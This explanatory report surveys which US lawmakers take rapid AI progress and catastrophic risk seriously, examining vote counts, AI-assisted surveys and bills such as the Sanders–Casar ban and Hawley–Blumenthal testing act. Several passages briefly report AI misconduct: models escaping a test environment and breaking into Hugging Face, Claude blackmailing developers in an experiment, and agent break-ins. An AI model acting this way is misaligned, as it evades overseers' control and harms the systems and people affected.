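# Who in the US Congress takes rapid AI progress seriously, and does technical knowledge explain it?

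## What counts as taking rapid AI progress seriously?

Until recently, few members of the United States Congress talked publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) that could equal or outdo people at most intellectual work, though a small group treated it as a real prospect. Dozens more members spoke up in September 2026, after a series of security incidents at AI companies and a researcher's widely read resignation. A few of the early group had trained as physicists or computer scientists. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey in which AI models collected and scored members' public statements, concluded from this that "those who know the technology fear it".

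Whether that is right depends partly on who said what and partly on what counts as taking AI seriously. Two senators may agree completely about how fast AI is advancing even if one wants more data centers, believing AI will decide the next war, and the other wants to halt development.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that drew on experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, set it at human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring how close AI is to that level with test batteries that psychologists use on people.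 The models of 2025 were far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so two informed observers of the same system could disagree about how far off AGI was.

Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field, but in Congress the word often has a lower threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (a Missouri Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (a Connecticut Democrat), uses it for AI that can match human performance across most domains, can work on its own for long stretches, and might alter itself in ways that escape human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders (a Vermont independent) and Representative Greg Casar (a Texas Democrat), sets a lower threshold still. It would ban any system that matches people "across a broad range of domains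 or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first of these categories is roughly what other people call AGI, so a member who wants to ban superintelligence may want to ban the same technology that a colleague hopes to see built as AGI.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The category changes as models improve, which makes it hard to define in law. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a vote of Congress.

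Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it in nearly the same words. Bengio and colleagues add that there must be no clear path to regaining control. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is far broader. Any one of seven conditions is enough, including that a system acts contrary to its instructions. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, in July 2026 models belonging to the AI company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, before anyone detected and contained them. This was a loss of control under the senators' definition but not under Bengio and colleagues'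 definition, because people got control back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus among the definitions it compared.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin for humanity. Loss of control is one route to it, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction.

### Expectation, concern and action

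Taking rapid AI progress seriously can mean expectation, concern or action. Expectation is the belief that very powerful AI may come soon. Concern is the fear that it could cause a catastrophe. Action is the use of a member's powers, for instance to write, back or block a law. People often conflate the three, though any of them can occur alone.

A member of Congress can expect rapid AI progress, be concerned about AI, or act on it without doing the other two. A senator who tells a business audience that machines will do most office work within five years, looks forward to it, and never touches an AI bill would show only expectation. A representative who dreads AGI but thinks it is fifty years away and a problem for her successors would show only concern. A third member might cosponsor a bill on AI testing because a friend in the state delegation asked, without any view on how fast the technology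 is moving or how dangerous it is. This would be only action, and it would be a mistake to infer a belief about AI from it.

The most common form of expectation without fear is race framing, the view that the main danger of AI is that China gets ahead. Every member whom *What Washington Says About AGI* lists as expecting AGI without fearing it is preoccupied with winning or losing that race. President Donald Trump stated the view most plainly in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI", Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. The same month, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to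 The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

People who see AI as a race with China may be as sure as any safety campaigner that AI will be decisive, which is why they find second place intolerable. But they usually favor the opposite policy, because rules that slow American companies seem to help a rival. Wanting to beat China at AI does not prove that a member expects AGI, just as wanting to beat China at shipbuilding does not prove that a member expects a revolution in ships. A member can also worry about both China and the technology itself. The survey's author counts Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, among those who fear the technology, but notes that he remains very focused on China.

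Congress as a body has already acted on an expectation of rapid AI progress. Its defense policy act for 2026 set up a steering committee of senior defense officials to forecast AI development, track what adversaries are building and plan for advanced systems such as AGI, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The act was enacted on December 18, 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027. The committee must also analyze risks, but a member of Congress could vote for all of this solely because of rivalry with China.

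### How Congress works

Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate. A bill must pass both chambers in the same form before it reaches the president, who can sign or veto it. The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and colleagues who add their names are cosponsors. Some members first publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before introduction. No committee has to consider a discussion draft.

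An introduced bill goes to a standing committee, a permanent panel responsible for a subject. Hawley's bill, cosponsored by Blumenthal, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs that committee. Chairs come from the majority party and largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, so a chair can usually block a bill by taking no action on it. Some chairs can also investigate. According to the National Law Review (2026), the chair of the House Oversight Committee can follow up a voluntary request with a subpoena, and need only consult the committee's senior minority member first. Each party's share of seats on House committees typically reflects its share of the chamber.

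A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for one subject. House Democrats were considering one on AI in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power over bills. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus has two chairs from each party, and its stated purpose is to inform policymakers about the technology, largely by bringing in experts from universities, government and business.

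A bill that gets through committee still needs floor time, a place on the full chamber's schedule for debate and votes. The Speaker controls that schedule in the House, and the majority leader controls it in the Senate. This control mattered in mid-September 2026, when ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that Speaker Johnson canceled votes that same week and the House began its election recess a day early.

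Republicans control both chambers until January 3, 2027, when Democrats take over. Republicans entered the November 3, 2026 elections with a 53-47 majority in the Senate and a narrow one in the House, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to the Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), with a recount and two runoffs leaving the final House number open. Smith and Worcester's *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader on December 1, by 38 votes to 12. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries, also of New York, for Speaker.

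The new majority will decide which AI bills come to a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic open to the minority. Democrats will therefore need at least four Republican senators to vote with them. Trump can also veto bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Ranking the evidence by its cost

We can't observe members' private beliefs, so we have to judge who takes AI seriously by their public words and actions, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. A useful test is how much time, staff work, or goodwill among party leaders, donors and voters a member gives up by acting, because a larger sacrifice is harder to explain as show.

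A public remark takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that a member takes rapid AI progress seriously. In September 2026 Cruz said on the television program *The View* that "this is scary stuff". As chair of the Commerce Committee, he could do much more than say so. Around the same time, he and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said they hoped to make progress on a bill about catastrophic AI risks. What he does with that bill will be far better evidence than the remark.

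Questions at a hearing require slightly more of a member, since they use up some of the member's few minutes with the witnesses and go on the record. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A question shows what is on a member's mind, though it doesn't commit them to an answer. At the same session, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's factory software to *Star Trek* and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

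A signed letter publicly ties a member's name to a demand, and the political risk of signing depends on who receives it. On August 10, 2026, 19 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Johnson asking for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, but members of the minority routinely criticize the other party's Speaker. Three of the ten members who signed the September letter were Republicans (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick), who were pressing their own Speaker to act on a subject where he had urged caution.

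The same goes for joining a caucus, which takes little effort but gives a member a lasting public label. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) thought it notable that seven of the 26 founders of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus were Republicans, because the White House opposes regulating AI.

Sponsoring a bill is riskier, because the sponsor has to settle on details that opponents can attack. Hawley and Blumenthal would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for staying out of a federal testing program. Sanders and Casar would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for breaking their ban. Cosponsors do less of the work and take less of the blame. Still, a bill with no chance of passing can be an easy way to send a message. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) made a similar point about the party's cost-of-living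 plans, which under a hostile president may serve mainly as material for the 2028 campaign.

The politically riskiest signal is a vote against one's own party, which can bring a primary challenger or the loss of a good committee seat. Such votes are also the rarest signal, partly because members lack courage and partly because leaders choose what comes to the floor, so a member may never get the chance to cast one. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of what a member believes. The ranking also has exceptions, since a Republican's letter to a Republican Speaker can easily be riskier than a Democrat's bill with no chance of passing.

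### Why statements are not beliefs

A reader who had recently started working in politics warned in a comment on *What Washington Says About AGI* that the survey records what members have said, not what they believe, and that their words should be compared with their votes. The same reader explained how a member can voice worry about a danger and still vote against every bill that addresses it. Legislation is complicated and always has flaws, so there is always a reason to say no. For example, a senator might reject the first AI bill because it burdens small companies, the second because it overrides state law and the third because it puts the wrong agency in charge. Each objection may be sincere, and even correct, but an outsider would struggle to tell this senator from one who never meant to support anything. Johnson's stated position, that Congress should establish safeguards without smothering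 the market in red tape, is compatible with voting for or against a given bill.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. A member who privately expects AGI within a few years may say nothing because voters ask about prices, or because party leaders would rather avoid the subject. The Senate Democrats' leadership election is a rare case that shows the gap between public and private positions, though on a different question. According to WPXI's *The Latest*, some senators withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated for committee assignments or leadership posts. He had a little more than 15 public commitments before the secret ballot and received 38 votes. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, had six commitments and received 12 votes.

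## How many members take it seriously, and how was that counted?

By January 2026, about 20 members of Congress, or 4 percent of the 535, had publicly taken AGI seriously. By a different count in November, 162 members of the incoming Congress, or 30 percent, were on record as taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. The number rose partly because far more members were talking about the subject by then, and partly because the two counts used different standards. AI models did most of the counting in both.

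### How the January survey worked

The lower number comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, which a user called zroe1 posted on January 16, 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, gives the user's name as Zephaniah Roe. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, first searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and took notes on them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on belief in AGI, concern about existential risk, and focus on competition with China. Roe told GPT-4o to base the existential risk score on fear of a danger to humanity and not just to the United States, so that worry about China would not be counted as worry about AI. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant,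 50 that China was one motive among several, and 100 that it was the only one. Roe then plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that rates members from left to right based on the bills they sponsor and cosponsor.

A language model generates text by giving every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number) a probability and then picking one. When scoring a member from 0 to 100, it might give "90" a probability of 70 percent and "30" a probability of 30 percent, so two runs on the same evidence could produce different scores. Instead of using a single pick, Roe multiplied each possible score by its probability and added the results, which gives this member 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72.

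Averaging reduces random variation in the scores, but it can't correct a consistent error. If GPT-4o tends to mistake tough talk about China for belief in AGI, the average will still be wrong. A score of 72 is also ambiguous, because it could reflect fairly firm belief or a compromise between two very different readings of the same person. In the comments, Roe agreed that the scores were noisy but thought they held much more signal than noise.

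Another technique is to show the model two members at a time, ask which one is more worried, and turn the wins and losses into a ranking, much as chess ratings do. This avoids the need for an absolute scale, but Roe could not have counted the members who take AGI seriously from the ranking alone, because someone would still have to choose a cutoff.

### What Roe found

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, and Roe left them off the plots. Roe judged "roughly 20" of the others to be "AGI-pilled", forum slang for being convinced that AGI is a serious prospect, and named 21. Fourteen are in the House (3 percent of the chamber) and seven are in the Senate (7 percent).

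Roe saw no party split in belief in AGI, and the list fits this, with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. But the parties differ greatly in what Roe says their members fear.

| Roe's description | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about safety (11) | Beyer, Blumenthal, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Sanders, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz | Hawley, Moran |
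| Somewhat or possibly worried (3) | Murphy | Crenshaw, Rounds |
| Focused on the race with China (7) | Slotkin | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Westerman |

The table leaves out some of Roe's qualifications. Roe called Don Beyer "mostly" worried about safety and noted that Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, had said very little in public. Of the seven members in the last row, Roe described five as concerned only about losing to China and two, Elissa Slotkin and Bruce Westerman, as concerned mainly about that.

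About half the list both expects AGI and fears it, while a third expects it and worries mainly about who reaches it first. Nine of the 11 members who fear AGI are on the Democratic side, and six of the seven focused on China are Republicans. If party were unrelated to these views, a split at least this uneven among the 18 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the group is very small, and one person assigned all the labels. When Roe plotted existential concern for every member with quotes, the result looked mostly like noise, and Democrats were in the majority only among the most worried.

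Roe found that most members had China in mind when they talked about AI, and that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to care only about China.

### Problems with the list

Some of the 21 members may not belong on Roe's list. Roe quotes Eric Burlison calling AI likely to be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", but many people who think AGI is a fantasy would say the same. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, warned that if the country falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison", but wanting to beat China doesn't show that she expects AGI. Either member may have said more elsewhere, but Roe doesn't give a cut-off score or describe what a member had to say to get on the list, so it is hard to know how close either came to being left off.

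The list probably also leaves people out. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which Tokuda asked whether a government's loss of control could give rise to an independent AGI, and Nathaniel Moran asked about the dangers of automating AI research. Both are on Roe's list. Dusty Johnson and Neal Dunn, Republicans from South Dakota and Florida, also spoke at the hearing but are not on the list. Johnson said that anybody who felt no urgency about the issue was "not paying attention", and that the testimony had probably frightened many of his colleagues. Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers. These omissions may not be errors, since someone can be alarmed by a hearing without believing in AGI, but the evidence for Johnson looks at least as strong as the quotes from Burlison and Mace.

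Roe verified every quote in the post and many more in the underlying data, and reported at least one minor mistake by Claude. These checks could catch a quote that a member never said, but not a member's most revealing statement if Claude had failed to find it. Roe only spot-checked the scores. When a commenter suggested a second pass with fresh models to catch invented quotes and missed statements, Roe agreed it would be a good idea.

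Missed members matter because the list is short. If Congress had no vacancies and Roe covered only voting members, about 363 people had quotes on AI but did not make the list. If the two models wrongly passed over 2 percent of them, about seven names would be missing, equal to a third of the list's length. Roe published the code and data, warned that the code was disorganized, and estimated that rerunning everything would cost about $300. Roe thought that even repeating only the scoring, with more detailed instructions, might give much more useful results.

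Roe left 151 members off the plots, treating their silence as missing data, which is reasonable. If the silent members took AGI seriously as often as the others did, about eight of them would join the list, raising the total from 21 to 29. If none of them did, it would stay at 21. Either way, the total is under 6 percent of Congress. It would be much higher only if silent members took AGI seriously more often than the others, and it is hard to see why they would, unless many were hiding their views.

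There was also a dispute in the comments about whether moderates are less worried. Roe noticed that a plot of existential concern against ideology looked vaguely like a U, with members at both ends more worried than those in the middle, but added that judging a graph by eye was hardly rigorous. A commenter replied that the U could appear even if ideology made no difference, because Congress has few moderates. If it had 40 moderates and 150 members on each side, and one in ten of each group was worried, the top of the plot would show 15 worried members on the left, four in the middle and 15 on the right, with an obvious gap. Moderates would be just as scarce among the unworried members at the bottom, but the dots there would be so dense that they would merge into a solid band and hide the gap.

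Roe found this plausible but still suspected that the U was real, and conceded that this was a personal opinion without strong evidence. The commenter's argument is more convincing, because the shape of a scatter plot can't show whether the U is real. Testing that would require calculating the share of each ideological group that is worried. Even then, so few moderates are worried that one or two statements could change the answer.

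### Beyer's guess

At a Punchbowl News conference in March 2026, Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, guessed that of 430 House members, "maybe 25 are paying attention" to AI policy in a serious way, according to MeriTalk. That is about 6 percent, nearly twice the share of the House on Roe's list.

The two numbers are close, but Beyer's doesn't confirm the other because he was counting members who follow AI policy closely, and they may still think AGI is nonsense. Beyer said that what attention there was had gone to drafting national rules after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Members can work on those rules without having any view about superintelligence. His number may also have been influenced by the colleagues he worked with. He served on the AI Task Force, a bipartisan group of 24 members that House leaders appointed in 2024, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every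 Member of Congress Feels About AI*.

Still, Beyer's guess has an advantage over a web search because he talks with his colleagues in the House. He can notice interest that they never express in public, or a lack of interest behind a polished statement.

Beyer explained the low number by saying that the others were serious people, but "they're not coming from technical backgrounds". He was then studying for a master's degree in computer science, and said the course had shown him how fast AI was changing.

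This resembles Roe's claim that those who know the technology fear it, but Beyer was saying that members without training tend not to notice what is happening in AI. He did not say that members with training are afraid, and he called himself an "AI optimist". A physicist in Congress who followed every new model and found nothing alarming would fit Beyer's claim but contradict Roe's. Beyer offered no evidence beyond his own impression, and a member might ignore AI policy for other reasons, such as sitting on committees that never deal with it.

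### Counts of other things

The most thorough count by a journalist found a sharp party divide. Anusha Mathur reviewed members' statements and bills in mid-2026 for NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, and found enough evidence to classify 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. (The article's party totals, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent took the opposite view.

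This doesn't contradict Roe's finding that belief in AGI crosses party lines, because Mathur measured attitudes to AI and its regulation. A Democrat could count as critical for objecting that data centers raise electricity bills, without having thought about AGI. A Republican who thinks AI will decide the contest with China, and so wants faster permits for power plants, could count as positive and also firmly believe in AGI.

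Unlike Roe, Mathur consulted the members, emailing every office to check her label. Ten members gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Press staff for Democrats she had marked as critical sent anxious messages and called her, and the final database had about 80 Democrats in that category, a dozen fewer than before, or a drop of roughly one in eight. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had told a roundtable that without preparation for AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". His office responded with a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation" while noting its dangers, and Mathur moved him to mixed. It is debatable whether such changes made the database more accurate. An office knows its member's views better than an outsider does, but it also has reasons to soften them, and Mathur noticed that some Democrats were uneasy about looking fully anti-AI.

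Campaign groups keep their own tallies, which mostly measure access. ControlAI, which wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence, reports briefing more than 100 people since mid-2025, a total that combines members of Congress and staff. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, but an office may be counted after a single meeting with an aide. At one early stage, the group had met 18 members in person. None of these numbers measures how many people were persuaded.

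ControlAI's British campaign produced better evidence, because it asked lawmakers to sign a statement about the risk from superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports that 125 had signed by May 5, 2026. Ninety-three of them sat in the Parliament at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two chambers, so about 7 percent of the 650 members of the House of Commons had signed. But ControlAI asked for these signatures, in more than 160 meetings, whereas the members on Roe's list mostly spoke up in the ordinary course of their work.

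### The November count

Roe's list was out of date by September 2026, when Hindustan Times reported that dozens of lawmakers were promoting plans to regulate AI models. Amram set out to replace it with a website that grades members on what they have said about existential risk, and published the first totals on November 19. Forty-two senators and 120 House members of the next Congress had an A or a B, the grades for statements that take catastrophic risk seriously.

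Amram's 162 members and Roe's 21 were counted by different criteria, so the difference doesn't show that belief in AGI grew almost eightfold in ten months. Amram graded concern, and the nearest equivalent in January is the 11 members Roe marked as worried about safety, or 14 with the doubtful cases. Catastrophic risk is also a broader category than AGI, since a senator can worry that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon without expecting machines to outthink people. Amram also collected members' posts on X (formerly Twitter), where a member can go on record in a single sentence. An ordinary web search can easily miss these posts.

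The two counts also cover different people. Based on the seat counts in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 53 more seats in the next Congress than they and their allies won in 2024. Since concern about AI is more common among Democrats, the election alone would have raised the total, but it can't account for most of the rise. Even if all 53 of those seats went to people with an A or a B, the rise would still include more than 100 others.

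Some of the rest surely reflects a real change in what members are willing to say. Chris Van Hollen, who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", has an A and Chuck Schumer has a B, but neither was on Roe's list.

In the new count, the Senate figure is more reliable than the House figure. Claude graded every member first. Amram then reviewed nearly every senator and changed only a few grades, which suggests that Claude applied the standard much as Amram would have. Amram checked the House grades less thoroughly, and many House members get little press coverage, so their grades may depend on one or two posts.

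## Which members without technical training took it up, and what do they expect?

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who trained as an accountant and a lawyer, thinks people alive today will see a species more intelligent than their own. The last time that happened, about 50,000 years ago, our ancestors were the new species, and he says it "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". The January survey quotes him without a date, so it's unclear whether he took up the subject early or late. He also doesn't say in the quote what Congress should do.

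Most of the other members who took powerful AI seriously by January 2026 also lacked a degree in computer science, engineering or physics. They disagree mainly over policy. Some would stop development, and others would have models tested before release. A third group fears economic and social upheaval more than rogue AI, and a fourth wants the United States to build powerful AI first.

### Stopping development

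On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Once the rules were in place, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a company would have to submit its plans to the department before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

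Sanders and Casar first published a definition of superintelligence broad enough to ban AGI, but they narrowed it in the full bill. The press release of September 23, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched people at everything would no longer meet the first half of the definition, though the pause would probably still apply to it.

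Another part of the bill, which may reach much further, would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. A chatbot that can play a convincing liar in a story arguably has some capacity to deceive, so a strict regulator could use this clause against models already on sale. Casar presumably wants a narrower reading, since he said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. A company that broke the rules could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces it to dissolve permanently.

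Sanders defends such drastic terms by arguing that AI executives acknowledge they don't fully understand their models and are losing control of the technology, so it is irresponsible to let them build stronger ones (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). His office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would halt or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those commitments. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

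This argument doesn't require a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. If it is decades away, banning it now does little harm, and if it is close, the ban might save everyone. Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The argument is weaker for the pause, which would delay useful systems immediately, however far off superintelligence is.

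The obvious objection to the bill is that Chinese labs could keep going while American companies pause. The bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban, but American companies would have to pause before any such agreement existed. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had objected to this, and said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reply to anyone who would leave safety to the companies, but it doesn't address the objection about China. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, also wants a deal with China. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more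 measured approach".

Sanders seems to have reached this position by adding extinction to his older worries about workers and the very rich. In March 2026 he proposed halting data center construction. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) open with industry leaders' warnings of catastrophe, starting with Elon Musk's, and include Musk's net worth. In June he introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Announcing it in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he listed threats to jobs, privacy and mental health and complained that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" were deciding the technology's future.

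Sanders's concern about the danger to humanity seems to be more than another argument against billionaires. A senator who cared only about who profits from AI would want to share the profits, as the June bill does, but would have no reason to outlaw the most valuable product. He had also said by January, before the security incidents of summer 2026, that the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people had thought. Still, these bills and press releases show which arguments he thinks will persuade others, and those may not be the ones that persuaded him. There is even less evidence about Casar's reasons. He cites the speed of progress since ChatGPT and complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", but neither remark explains how he became interested in the subject.

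### Testing before release

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to find out how dangerous AI models are before settling on permanent rules. Both are lawyers and former state attorneys general. They have worked on AI together since 2023, when they led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That September they proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a license.

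Their 2025 bill is milder. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers, then report the risks they found.

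A developer would have to take part in the program to release its model, but the bill does not require the model to pass. A company could receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The department would have 360 days from the bill's enactment to recommend permanent rules, which could include licenses. It would also have to draw up options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arrive. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

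There is a reasonable case for stopping short of licenses, because a regulator that grants them needs a test that can tell safe models from dangerous ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point at a June 2025 hearing on AI and China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Asked whether testing should be mandatory for high-risk uses, he said it was too early to tell because people first had to design and agree on the tests. Anthropic would have been subject to any such rule. Some senators no longer want to wait. By December 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill that would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

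A bigger weakness is that Hawley and Blumenthal's ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. Models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Government testers might have spotted the danger earlier, but the ban would not have prevented the break-in.

The best argument for the bill is that people who disagree about extinction can all support it. Hawley himself said on September 30, 2026, that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That is hard to square with his place among the January survey's safety worriers, but it is consistent with a bill whose purpose is to collect data. He was also impatient with executives who warned of catastrophe while seeking an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules, and dismissed "all of this talk about the end of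 the world, but don't blame us". He proposed making companies liable for damage by recklessly designed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Two weeks earlier, he and Blumenthal had sent congressional leaders a letter pressing for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a passage about cyberattacks rather than superintelligence, in which they wrote that recent break-ins by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to wreak havoc on computer infrastructure.

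Hawley seems to have several reasons for his interest. Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) lists national security, civil liberties and labor protections as concerns and targets "Big Tech". He has also said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanism is the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, so his objection may be partly moral or religious. His focus on liability might come from his time as attorney general, though that is a guess. Blumenthal has insisted that AI is no longer "science fiction or fantasy", which shows how urgent he thinks it is but doesn't explain what convinced him.

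### Jobs, democracy and meaning

Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, worries that democracy could collapse under "both the economic and the spiritual impacts of advanced AI". He was on record early. Transformer noted that he had published a piece similar to Pete Buttigieg's the week before the former transportation secretary wrote, in June 2025, that AI would change human life as much as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The word "spiritual" suggests that Murphy is thinking about what people live for as well as what they earn. It is unclear what first drew him to the subject.

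This position is strong because it doesn't depend on the technology going wrong. An AI that obeyed every instruction and did most jobs more cheaply than people would be enough to cause the upheaval Murphy fears. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, said at the June 2025 hearing that many AI companies openly aim to replace people at every job, and that he feared people would become not just unemployed but "unemployable". Retraining helps displaced workers only if there are other jobs that machines can't do.

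Other Democrats at the hearing asked what to do about AI's effect on jobs. Shontel Brown told the witnesses that automation and offshoring had already hurt her district in northeast Ohio, and asked how to avoid repeating those mistakes. Ro Khanna of California raised others' proposals to change the tax code to favor hiring people over robots and to create a Roosevelt-style public agency that would give young people their first jobs. Clark replied that Congress should start by getting more data from AI companies, including his own. "Data is fine, but anything else?" Khanna asked, and Clark said the data would show what to do next.

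Someone who expects superintelligence soon could object that these remedies assume governments will still be in charge. A jobs program would not help if machines had taken control. A supporter of Murphy's view could answer that voters already understand layoffs, and that a Congress unable to deal with them is unlikely to handle less familiar problems.

### Getting there first

Members who mainly fear losing to China don't all expect the same technology. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, comes closest to describing AGI. He has said that the finish line in the AI race is less clear than it was for the moon landing, and that it may be "human-level or greater machine cognition". Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, compares winning the "war for AI" to having the world's reserve currency, an enormous advantage that AI could provide without ever matching human abilities. Rick Crawford, an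 Arkansas Republican, says only that the race is moving faster than many think.

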